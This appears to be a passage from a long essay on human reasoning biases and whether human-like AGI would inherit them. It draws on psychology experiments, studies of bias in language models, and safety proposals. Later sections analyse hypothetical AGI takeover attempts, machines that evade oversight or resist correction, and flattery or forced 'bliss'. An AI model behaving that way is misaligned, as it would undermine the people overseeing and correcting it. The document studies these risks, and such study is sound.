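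Doctors face the same kind of problem when they interpret a test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test for it gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. A patient with no other signs of the disease tests positive. If 1,000 people took the test, we would expect one to have the disease, and we can assume that the test would detect it. About 50 of the 999 healthy people would also test positive. Only one of the roughly 51 people who test positive would be ill, so the patient's chance of having the disease is about 2 per cent.

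A study published in 1978 found that most of the doctors and medical students who tried this problem gave too high an answer. Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues gave it to 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014). Only 14 answered correctly, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Greenspun (2015), in a blog post also titled *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math*, reports that the most common answer was 95 per cent, given by 27 people. They may have reasoned that a test that is wrong about 5 per cent of healthy people must be right about 95 per cent of the people who test positive. But those are different groups, and nearly everyone in this example is healthy.

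### Do the findings hold up?

Psychologists have failed to replicate some of their field's famous results, but these four have replicated fairly well. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated tests of 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. It found that anchoring was at least as strong as in the earlier research and that the framing effect in the disease problem was about half its original size. However, the project put the high or low figure in the question instead of spinning a wheel, and results for anchors that are obviously random have been more mixed.

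Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, and mostly disagree about what it means. The two studies of doctors, more than thirty years apart, suggest that base-rate neglect also persists, at least when people get the problem in percentages.

### An argument in four steps

An opponent of human-like AGI can use these results to argue against copying people:

1. People make systematic errors.
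2. The errors come from the architecture of the human mind.
3. A copy of that architecture would make the same errors.
4. In a very powerful system, those errors would be dangerous.

The experiments strongly support the claim that people err systematically, but they don't show how often people err in everyday life. Tversky and Kahneman looked for problems on which a shortcut and the correct method give different answers. They compare such shortcuts to judging distance partly by how sharply one can see an object, which works well on most days but makes things seem too far away in fog. In their 1974 paper, they write that heuristics are generally quite useful. The 85 per cent error rate on the Linda problem is therefore little guide to how often people misjudge their neighbours.

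The other steps are less certain. People might make an error because of how their minds work, because of how someone presents the problem, or because they have too little time to think. An engineer could deal with each cause differently.

### Is the mind at fault, or the percentages?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue that researchers had blamed the mind too quickly for reasoning errors. A pocket calculator would produce nonsense if someone could enter Roman numerals, even though it can multiply. They think people have a similar difficulty with percentages, which came into common use only in the nineteenth century. Before that, people learned how often things happened by seeing individual cases over time, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage expect the mind to work best with counts of cases.

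They illustrate this with a problem about breast cancer screening. One per cent of women in a certain group have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of the women who have it and for 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8 per cent

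In an earlier study that they cite, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70 and 80 per cent.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage then imagine an old physician in a society without writing, who faces a different disease with the same underlying numbers. She has seen 1,000 people in her life, and 10 of them had the disease. Eight of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 others. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the two groups who had it:

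8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078, or 7.8 per cent

The answer is the same, but the calculation is much easier. She doesn't need to remember the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how rare the disease is. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call counts that keep this information "natural frequencies." In their experiments, people with no statistical training used a correct Bayesian method for up to half of their answers when the problem came in this form.

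Doctors also did better with natural frequencies, which are counts rather than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46 per cent of physicians' answers were correct when they worked from counts. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, which discusses the same research, reports that only about 10 per cent were correct when they worked from percentages. A similar change reduces the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. According to the forum post *Reasoning with frequencies vs. reasoning with probabilities*, only 13 per cent of people made this error when Gigerenzer rewrote the task without mentioning probabilities.

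Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in 1996. They had themselves reported in 1983 that frequencies help, and they attributed this to cues that make it obvious when one group is part of another. If you picture 100 women like Linda and count the bank tellers, you can hardly avoid noticing that the feminist bank tellers are among them. On this view, counts help people see the structure of a problem, but people still use misleading shortcuts when they fail to see it.

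Tversky and Kahneman (1983) also found evidence that people make conjunction errors when estimating frequencies. They asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and the median was 4.7. Every word of the first kind is also a word of the second kind, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. People made this error even though the questions asked for counts, not probabilities, because they could think of "ing" words more easily.

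In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a blog post about the exchange, Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's programme but not with his wish to overturn the original findings. That seems right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage fairly complain that "judging by resemblance" is too vague to explain when people will go wrong. But physicians still got more than half of their answers wrong when given natural frequencies. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, a 2015 review, describes general agreement that making the relations between groups visible helps, whatever the reason.

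The doctors had the same brains whether the problem used percentages or counts, so their errors must depend partly on how the numbers were presented. This weakens the claim that the errors come from the architecture. Engineers who built a human-like machine could give it a calculator, or a simple program that turned percentages into counts before passing them on. This would work for a screening test, where the numbers are available. It would help much less when the machine had to judge a stranger's character from a few remarks, because there would be no numbers to convert.

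### When it makes sense to stop thinking

Other errors may come from a lack of time and computing power. Resource rationality is the view that a mind should be judged by how well it uses the time and computation it has, not by whether it always reaches the ideal answer. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues have applied this idea to anchoring. On this view, a person could think sensibly and still end up too close to the anchor.

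Suppose the right answer to a question is 25, and a woman starts from an anchor of 65. Her first guess is 40 units off. Each time she thinks a little longer, she removes a fifth of the remaining error, so after *n* steps the error is 40 × 0.8ⁿ. Each step also takes effort. If a step costs her as much as *c* units of error, she does best by making this total as small as possible:

40 × 0.8ⁿ + *c* × *n*

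If *c* is 1, she should stop after ten steps. The tenth step removes about 1.07 units of error, which is just worth the effort, but an eleventh would remove only 0.86. Her answer after ten steps is 29.3, which is 4.3 too high. If each step took less effort, it would be worth taking more of them.

| Cost of each step | Best number of steps | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 20.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.3 |
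| 0.1 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.05 |

Suppose a man gets the same question with an anchor of 10 and the same penalty of 1 unit per step. He starts only 15 units off, so he should stop after five steps, with an answer of about 20. His answer and the woman's differ by about 9 units because of their anchors, although neither would have gained by thinking longer. If the penalty had been only 0.01 per step, both would have answered almost exactly 25.

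The example is simplified, since someone who knew how much error remained would already know the answer. In real versions of the theory, the person works with uncertain estimates. Some evidence also counts against the theory. Paying people for accuracy should reduce anchoring by making each step more worthwhile, but Tversky and Kahneman's payments did not. Joseph Simmons and colleagues found in 2010 that payment does help when people are sure which way to adjust, which would explain part of the discrepancy. The theory also needs separate evidence of how much effort thinking takes, because a theorist who can choose that amount freely can make almost any mistake look sensible.

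If the account is even partly right, some human errors would be smaller in a machine that needed less time and effort to think. The clearest example is the error made by students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post about human and machine intelligence, attributes many human limits to biology. Brains are short of space and energy, and they send signals along slow nerve fibres, which a machine with the same general organisation would not need.

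Extra computation does not correct an error that is fixed in the design. Suppose the woman's way of thinking leads her towards 35 when the right answer is 25. Starting from 65, she is almost exactly at 35 after 30 steps, and another thousand steps would still leave her 10 units from the right answer. Base-rate neglect may be an error of this kind. The calculation needs only a few multiplications, but a mind that never thinks to include the base rate will get the wrong answer however fast it runs.

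Some biases may also exist because they were useful for something other than accuracy. The same blog post argues that human survival depended heavily on getting on with a group, and that people could sometimes do better by being likeable than by being right. If so, engineers who copied human social drives to make a machine cooperative might also copy some of these biases. For example, a machine that badly wanted its colleagues' approval might become too ready to believe what they believed, and more computing power might only help it find better arguments for agreeing.

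### Which copy would inherit what?

A whole brain emulation would begin with all of the original person's biases, including those caused by limited computing power. Someone who had learned to stop after ten steps would still have that habit when she woke up as software, even though she could then easily take more. She would still be 4.3 units off until she learned to think for longer.

A brain-like AGI might adapt more easily, because it would learn when to stop thinking while running on its own hardware. It could also be educated differently. If people do badly with percentages partly because they seldom practise with them, a machine that practised from the start might do well. But it would probably keep any error caused by the learning principles its makers copied. In a hand-built architecture such as ACT-R or Soar, the programmers can leave out a known weakness if they understand the mechanism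 that causes it and the system doesn't need that mechanism for something else.

A system can also have human biases without a human architecture, as experiments on LLMs have found. An AI that isn't modeled on the human mind may therefore still make human errors.

### Mistakes made by a powerful machine

The last step in the argument is that human errors would be dangerous in a very powerful system. A single doctor who misreads a positive result can frighten a patient or give her a treatment she doesn't need. If a machine made the same mistake while screening a million people for the disease described earlier, with the same test, it would find about 1,000 people who had the disease but also classify nearly 50,000 healthy people as almost certainly ill.

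In the 2014 study, 14 of the 61 people knew the right answer and could have corrected the others. If a hospital replaced all its doctors with copies of one mind that neglected base rates, it would lose that safeguard. Developers would need to build in some variety or check the copies' work by a different method.

Overconfidence could do even more harm. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper describes studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value of an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2 per cent of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30 per cent of the time. People also tend to overestimate the chance that a plan with many parts will succeed. If a plan needs 20 independent steps to work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working, the plan has only about a 36 per cent chance of success. Tversky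 and Kahneman suggest that people start from the chance that a single step will work and don't lower it enough. People similarly tend to underestimate the chance that a system such as a nuclear reactor will fail when many parts could each cause a failure. A powerful machine with this overconfidence might take enormous risks while sincerely reporting that it had been careful.

These are good reasons to test a human-like system for known biases and to keep it away from decisions where those biases would matter most. They are weaker reasons to prefer a different design, because a machine that reasons almost perfectly toward a bad goal could do more damage than one that often miscalculates. Some researchers have suggested deliberately giving an AGI human biases as a safeguard. The four-step argument concerns only whether a machine would judge correctly, so it cannot show which design would be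 safer overall.

### Preferences that depend on the wording

The disease problem also raises a difficulty for those who hope that a human-like machine would have human values. Suppose a machine copied the students' pattern of choice exactly. An official could get it to choose the certain option by telling it how many people each programme would save, or get it to gamble by telling it how many would die under the same programmes. Its engineers still wouldn't know whether it preferred the certain option.

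Another problem in the 1981 paper shows people choosing against their own interests. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to look at two choices before making either. The first was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent chose the certain gain and the risky loss, while only 3 per cent chose the risky gain and the certain loss.

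| Combination | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain gain and risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Risky gain and certain loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined results, all of them chose the better one.

In this case people have an obvious way to resolve the inconsistency, since nobody wants to be $10 worse off for no reason. A machine that combined its choices before acting would serve them better than one that copied their separate answers. The disease problem has no such obvious resolution. One person who noticed the inconsistency might decide always to save 200 people for certain, and another always to take the chance of saving everyone. Both would be consistent, but in a real epidemic their policies could lead to very different numbers of deaths.

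A machine might have to make such a decision about itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the argument that others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, so an AGI that understood this and wanted to act efficiently would modify itself to be more consistent. Its makers could not assume that it would decide as they would.

People can choose inconsistently and still have values worth copying. Both groups in the disease problem wanted fewer people to die, but they differed in how much risk they would accept. A human-like machine might therefore share people's general concerns but lack an exact rule for weighing them. A machine that wasn't human-like would have the same problem if it learned its values from people's choices, because it would receive the same inconsistent evidence.

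### Getting by without an ideal reasoner

The research on errors is also relevant to how hard it would be to build AGI. An ideal reasoner would consider every possible explanation of what it saw, give each the correct probability, and choose the action with the best expected result. This takes an impossible amount of computation for all but small problems. If general intelligence required it, neither people nor machines could be generally intelligent.

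People accomplish a great deal without reasoning perfectly. They judge probability by resemblance, anchor their estimates on numbers they have just seen, and neglect base rates, yet they have built hospitals and developed the probability theory used to identify these errors. Part of their success comes from writing, calculation and other people's criticism, which compensate for weaknesses in individual judgement. Engineers who want to reproduce human competence can therefore aim for a system that is good enough to learn and to use such aids.

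This somewhat supports the view that copying human cognition is feasible, but the shortcuts could still be numerous and hard to identify. Experiments on reasoning errors don't show whether the mind is mostly a collection of specialised tricks or, as Byrnes thinks, mostly the product of a few general learning methods.

The same evidence also supports the case for building something unlike a human. If rough methods are enough for general intelligence, human methods may not be the only ones that work. The blog post *There are no free lunches* points out that people already know more accurate methods than their intuitive ones, but have to apply them slowly and with computers. It suggests that an artificial system could have such methods built in from the start.

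## Whether machines inherit human biases

Large language models learn from human text but are not organised like brains, so studying them is a partial test of whether human errors require a human-like architecture. If LLMs make the same mistakes as people, opponents of copying the human mind can't assume that a different design would avoid those mistakes.

Early models made some of the same mistakes as people. In 2023 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, a model from 2020, made the usual human error on the Linda problem. Later that year Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that several intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

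Recent models do better still on this kind of problem. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, in 18.8 per cent of judgements, against 58.5 per cent for people. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested newer models on 50 such items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 made no errors, and Mistral Large made errors on 10 per cent. But the same models' probability estimates moved the wrong way roughly 30 per cent of the time on a second test, in which the estimates should have moved steadily in one direction as some factor increased.

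A correct answer to the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model avoids the conjunction fallacy, because many textbooks print the problem with its answer. A model could have memorised that answer and still commit the fallacy on an unfamiliar problem.

### Anchoring persists

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used less famous questions. He took 30 management scenarios from an existing set of bias tests and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The scenarios covered six biases, and each had a neutral version and a version with something irrelevant added, such as an anchor. His score for a bias is

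(average answer with the addition − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

with the sign arranged so that a positive score means a shift in the direction people usually err. Suppose a model has to divide a budget by choosing one of 11 options, and on average it chooses option 6. If a question about whether it wants to allocate more than 74 per cent moves its average choice to option 8, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

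Anchoring was the only bias that the models clearly showed in the same direction as humans. On four of the other five biases, including framing, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction, though with five scenarios per bias, only the framing result was statistically reliable. A model that overcorrects for framing still has a bias, though not the human one, because irrelevant wording changes its answer.

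Kraishan also found no sign that models that reason at length before answering are less biased. But the models didn't think for much longer when he let them. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, or fragments of text, whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192. This weakens the result as evidence against the resource-rational explanation of anchoring, which implies that more thinking should help. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios. This is promising, but five scenarios are too few to be sure.

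Other researchers disagree about whether stronger models anchor less. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, two studies from 2025 found less anchoring in reasoning models, while one from 2026 found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when researchers told them to ignore the anchor. Memorisation is less likely to explain Kraishan's results than the Linda results because his scenarios aren't famous, although they have been public since 2024. His experiment doesn't show where the anchoring came from.

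### Data, training or architecture?

An LLM could acquire a bias from the text it learns to predict in pretraining, from the later training that makes it useful, or from the design of its network. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of the first two. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on both of the sets of example instructions and answers that developers had used to finish training them. They ran each combination three times and measured 32 biases in the resulting models.

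The models' biases depended more on which pretrained model the researchers had started from than on which set of instructions they used in the later training. This suggests that the later training was not the main source of the biases. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Even the highest of these is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

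Later training still changed scores on one test, which measured how much a conclusion's believability affects a model's judgment of a valid argument. Both models scored close to zero after pretraining. After each model's own later training, T5 scored 0.50, in the human direction, and OLMo scored −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the models' instructions, most versions of each model still scored in that model's original direction. Later training seems to have brought out a tendency each model already had.

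OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training text, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much more alike, so the text is the more likely source. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the pattern, because the tests for 30 of the 32 biases came out in October 2024, after developers had pretrained all four models.

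Developers now do far more training after the pretraining stage, and its effects are easier to see. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments and measured how well LLMs predicted them. Models that had only been pretrained predicted the responses better than versions of the same models that had been trained further. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

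The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They haven't tested this directly, but it fits the improvement on the Linda problem. A model might have memorised some of the published experiments, but that would not easily explain the difference, since each finished model was trained from the pretrained model it was compared with.

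Later training can also add biases. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared LLMs with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to act to whether to hold back. Cheung and her colleagues traced both tendencies mainly to the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, cite the yes-or-no bias as one that researchers have found only in LLMs.

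Memorising dilemmas wouldn't explain why models' answers change with the wording. But this sensitivity is also a reason to be careful with any single result about machine morality. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgements don't hold.

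### A model trained on 60,000 people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a model meant to reproduce human behaviour, including the errors that most developers try to remove. They took Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

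The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict their choices. It typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the option the person chose, compared with 56 per cent for the unmodified Llama and 57 per cent for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the log-likelihoods in the paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well on some tasks that its extra training had not covered. For example, it was trained on an experiment in which people choose spaceships to look for treasure, and it could also predict choices in a version about magic carpets.

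Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on human choices, is the best evidence that human data can make a machine behave more like a person without a human-like architecture. The network hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from the human choices. Memorisation can't easily explain the improvement, because Llama could have memorised the same published studies and did worse.

Critics object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching people's behaviour shows that a model shares their mental mechanisms. Other critics found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions from its input, or left only the person's earlier choices. It might therefore have been continuing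 a sequence, much as someone could guess the next letter in ABABA without knowing what the letters meant.

The critics had each examined four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion in 27. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed parts of the input and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained.

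| Input to the model | Advantage over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Everything the participant saw | 100% |
| No task instructions | 84% |
| Generic phrases, such as "a shape", in place of what the participant saw and the results of each choice | −12% |
| Only a minimal instruction and the participant's past choices | −26% |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. The instructions mattered little, as the critics had found, but the models clearly depended on what participants had seen and been told. This largely answers the charge that they relied on a shortcut, at least for these smaller models. Oh and Gobet still agree with the more basic criticism, because such models "commit to no architecture and no mechanism".

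That criticism matters more to someone who wants to use Centaur to explain human thought than to someone worried about inherited errors, since a machine that anchors its estimates will give bad advice whatever the mechanism. The criticism also means that Centaur's success gives no reason to expect it to behave like a person outside the kinds of experiment researchers have tried.

### What language models can't reveal about a copied brain

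The experiments on LLMs show that a machine can have human biases without a human-like architecture, but they don't show whether such an architecture would be enough to produce those biases. An LLM might anchor its estimates because it was trained on text by people who anchor theirs, while people do so because of how their memory and attention work. In that case, a machine that copied human memory and attention could have the bias even if it had never been trained on human writing.

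Good results from LLMs don't carry over to brain-like AGI either. If GPT-5 rarely makes the conjunction error, that may be because its developers trained it heavily on problems with correct answers. A brain-like AGI might respond to the same training as a person does, by learning the rule for textbook problems but failing to apply it when someone describes an interesting stranger. The most direct test would be to let a brain-like system learn in an artificial world without people and then give it judgement problems it could understand, but nobody has such a system.

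The source of a bias also determines how developers can fix it. LLM developers can change the training text or train the model further. If a bias came from the brain's learning principles, the builders of a brain-like AGI might have to change the principles they set out to copy. For now, experiments on people, such as those that replaced percentages with counts, are better evidence about a brain-like AGI than any findings from LLMs.

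### Human limits on purpose

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose deliberately giving an AGI human limits and weaknesses so that it never becomes much more capable than the people in charge of it. They have in mind a system that emulates the brain with neural networks, because they think it would be hard to work out equivalent limits for a very different design.

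Some of the limits Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose apply to hardware. They would restrict the machine's computing speed and cap its working memory at two or three items. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because the machine could then keep nearly all of Wikipedia. That limit looks unrealistic with current technology. Llama, which is not an AGI, has 70 billion parameters that take up about 35 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, as they were for Centaur. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight constraints.

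The other limits are psychological. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 human biases that they think could make an AGI safer, though they warn that some could cause irrational behaviour and that designers should introduce them cautiously. Each supposed benefit needs checking for the case where the machine starts with a bad aim, since that is when a safeguard matters most.

The bandwagon effect is the tendency to adopt whatever beliefs are common in one's group. Trazzi and Yampolskiy expect it to lead an AGI to take on the human values of the people around it. This depends on who belongs to the group. In a hospital with five nurses and fifty copies of the AGI, most of the group would be machines. A mistaken aim that spread among them would look to each one like the general opinion, and an engineer who objected would be outnumbered. If the machine counted only its supervisors as its group, the bias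 would make correction easier, because the machine would change its mind when they did, but it would also adopt their mistakes.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that an AGI with this bias would keep finding reasons to think it should help people. It would do the same for any other belief it started with. Suppose an AGI that runs a care home puts the odds at 9 to 1 that its new night-time routine is good for the residents. Three residents thank it and ten complain. An unbiased machine might double the odds for each thank-you and halve them for each complaint:

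9 × 2³ × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.07, or a probability of about 7 per cent

It would drop the routine. A machine with confirmation bias might give each thank-you its full weight but multiply the odds by 0.9 for each complaint:

9 × 2³ × 0.9¹⁰ = 25, or a probability of about 96 per cent

A machine with confirmation bias could become more confident after ten complaints. The same bias would protect a machine with good aims from ten people trying to talk it into something cruel. But designers want a safeguard in case they have made a mistake, and this bias would make the mistake much harder to correct.

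Functional fixedness is the failure to see that an object has uses beyond its ordinary one. In the classic demonstration, people asked to fix a candle to a wall don't notice that the box holding their drawing pins could serve as a shelf. Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that an AGI with this limitation would use objects only as people do, and would not hack anything. This proposal is better than the others because it restricts the machine's methods but not its aims, so it would neither entrench a bad aim nor make the machine resist correction. However, shooting is the ordinary use of a gun, and people routinely use computers to break into other computers, so a machine could do great harm without any originality. The machine would also be less useful, since it would be unlikely to notice that an old drug might treat a new disease.

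System justification is the tendency to defend existing social arrangements. The hope is that an AGI with this bias would defend human values and not promote revolution. If the existing arrangements included strong human control over AI, the bias would help to preserve that control. But a machine with this bias in 1850 would have defended slavery wherever it was legal. If a dictator took power with an AGI's help, the bias could lead the AGI to defend the new regime. An AGI with this bias might also oppose new laws to restrict AI, since those would change existing arrangements.

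Other biases on the list could backfire more directly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest that the planning fallacy, which makes people underestimate how long a plan will take, would prevent an AGI from planning a successful takeover. The fallacy might make the attempt fail, but it would also make the machine more willing to try, and a failed attempt could still kill people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also recommend a preference for inaction, which LLMs already seem to have in moral dilemmas. Dentella and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit only one. A car with a bias towards inaction would carry straight on, and they point out that this is not a neutral choice.

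The spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them, looks more promising. An AGI with this bias would behave as if someone were watching even when nobody was. This would be useful even if the AGI had bad aims, as long as it expected people to punish bad behaviour. But it would work only while the AGI overestimated how often people checked, and an AGI able to learn might discover the true rate.

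Giving a machine a human bias may be easier than making the bias last. Centaur shows that developers can train a model to choose more as people do, but the usual training for correct answers seems to make models choose less like people. A machine could also get around a weakness without removing it, as people do when they use a calculator or ask a colleague to check their work. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore forbid the AGI to change its own code or acquire more hardware. They admit that this may be very hard to enforce and may conflict with corrigibility, a machine's readiness to let people correct it. They also say that nobody could turn their design into a safe superintelligence. At best it would give people more time, provided other developers didn't build a machine without the handicaps.

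## Whether human values come with human-like intelligence

A machine could reason like a person, mistakes included, without sharing any human goals. Whether a human-like AGI would be kind therefore depends on whether human values come with human intelligence. Byrnes thinks they don't, because he traces intelligence and motives to different parts of the brain. Jilk, Herd and colleagues think the two develop together and would be hard to separate.

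### Baking bread for Zoe

In Byrnes's model, the brain's learning subsystem, chiefly the cortex, builds a picture of the world and uses it to plan. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies the rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from such rewards.

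This is easier to believe about hunger than about wanting a friend's approval, because the steering subsystem has no concept of a friend. Byrnes explains this desire with a drive he calls "Approval Reward". According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, this drive acts most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. If one of them seems to feel good, the other feels good too.

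Suppose a man bakes bread for Zoe. His brainstem has crude circuits that react to faces and voices, but nothing in it represents Zoe or bread. His cortex has learned about both. When she tastes the bread and smiles, his cortex works out that she is pleased. On Byrnes's account, thinking about her pleasure briefly gives him a faint version of the same feeling. The steering subsystem can detect that feeling, along with signs that he is attending to another person. It responds with reward, which strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it.

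A week later he imagines Zoe's smile, finds the thought pleasant and starts baking. In time the reward spreads to related thoughts, and he may take pride in being someone who bakes for his friends, even when Zoe is away. Byrnes thinks the same drive leads people to follow norms, seek status and avoid blame. It could also tempt the man to claim he baked a loaf that he bought from a shop.

Byrnes calls this account a sketch. He pieced it together from what neuroscientists know about separate parts of the brain, and nobody has traced the whole process by which Zoe's smile leads to the baker's next loaf.

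### A slot in the source code

The makers of a brain-like AGI would have to write the steering part themselves. Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they want. A bakery chain might reward its machine for revenue, which would give the machine a motive that no human baby has. It would still learn and plan as people do. It could learn as much about Zoe as her friend knows, including what makes her smile, because this would help it sell her bread. But her smile would matter to it only as a sign that she might buy something.

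Byrnes supports this with evidence from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Activating these cells can change how a mouse behaves without any training. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues stimulated an aggression region in male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory activated a different group of cells in male mice that would normally attack pups, and the mice groomed the pups instead.

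He also points to MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance. He says that if its programmers set every reward to zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. His philosophical argument comes from David Hume, who held that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. Byrnes argues that the cortex alone could only predict what will happen, so something else has to make one outcome better than another.

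The mouse experiments are good evidence that specific innate circuits can switch social behaviour on and off. They are weaker evidence about compassion for strangers, and Byrnes is assuming that the human hypothalamus works in a similar way. The MuZero example shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward to aim at, but not that the reward has to involve other people. Programmers have built agents that explore because they are rewarded for finding novelty, and nobody can be sure what such an agent would come to care about if it were as intelligent as a person. Hume's principle is also disputed, as Byrnes acknowledges. Still, Byrnes's main conclusion requires only that the same learning method can work with very different rewards. Existing software already shows this, since the same program will learn to win or lose at chess depending on which result is rewarded.

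### Two ways to fill the slot

In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes compares two kinds of AGI, controlled and social-instinct, which would need different reward functions. The makers of a controlled AGI might want it to design a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and would look for rewards that produced exactly that motive. The makers of a social-instinct AGI would first have to work out how human social drives work, and would improve them if possible before installing them.

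Nature contains no example of a controlled AGI, so Byrnes can't rule out that building one is impossible. He is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because they sometimes make people behave well. He recommends working on both approaches. Engineers could use control methods while debugging a social-instinct AGI, and could add social drives to a controlled AGI to protect against wildly unexpected behaviour.

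Some human drives would be undesirable in an artificial general intelligence. Byrnes thinks that separate circuits produce compassion for friends and pleasure in other people's misfortunes, so engineers might strengthen the compassion and remove the malice. However, he expects side effects and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

Byrnes's work has moved gradually from neuroscience to engineering. He published his sketch of the social circuits in 2024, and in 2025 he wrote about how they might explain everyday behaviour. In January 2026 he added "reward function design" to the research he recommends, complaining that researchers have always been much more interested in how to maximise rewards than in what to reward. In July 2026 he published long notes on what might happen if engineers gave a machine similar social drives.

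The notes discuss Approval Reward and a second drive, "Sympathy Reward", which makes someone care about other people's pleasure and pain. Byrnes worries that a powerful machine with only this second drive would force bliss on everyone, perhaps with drugs. A machine that also wanted approval would have a reason to respect what people wanted, but a machine that wanted only approval could become a flatterer.

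The balance between the two drives would be difficult to set. Imagine a care robot that scores each option by adding the pleasure it expects Zoe to feel to *a* times the approval it expects from her. Visiting her gives 3 units of pleasure and 4 of approval. Drugging her gives 10 units of pleasure, but −8 of approval, because she would hate the idea. The scores are

visit: 3 + 4*a*  drug: 10 − 8*a*

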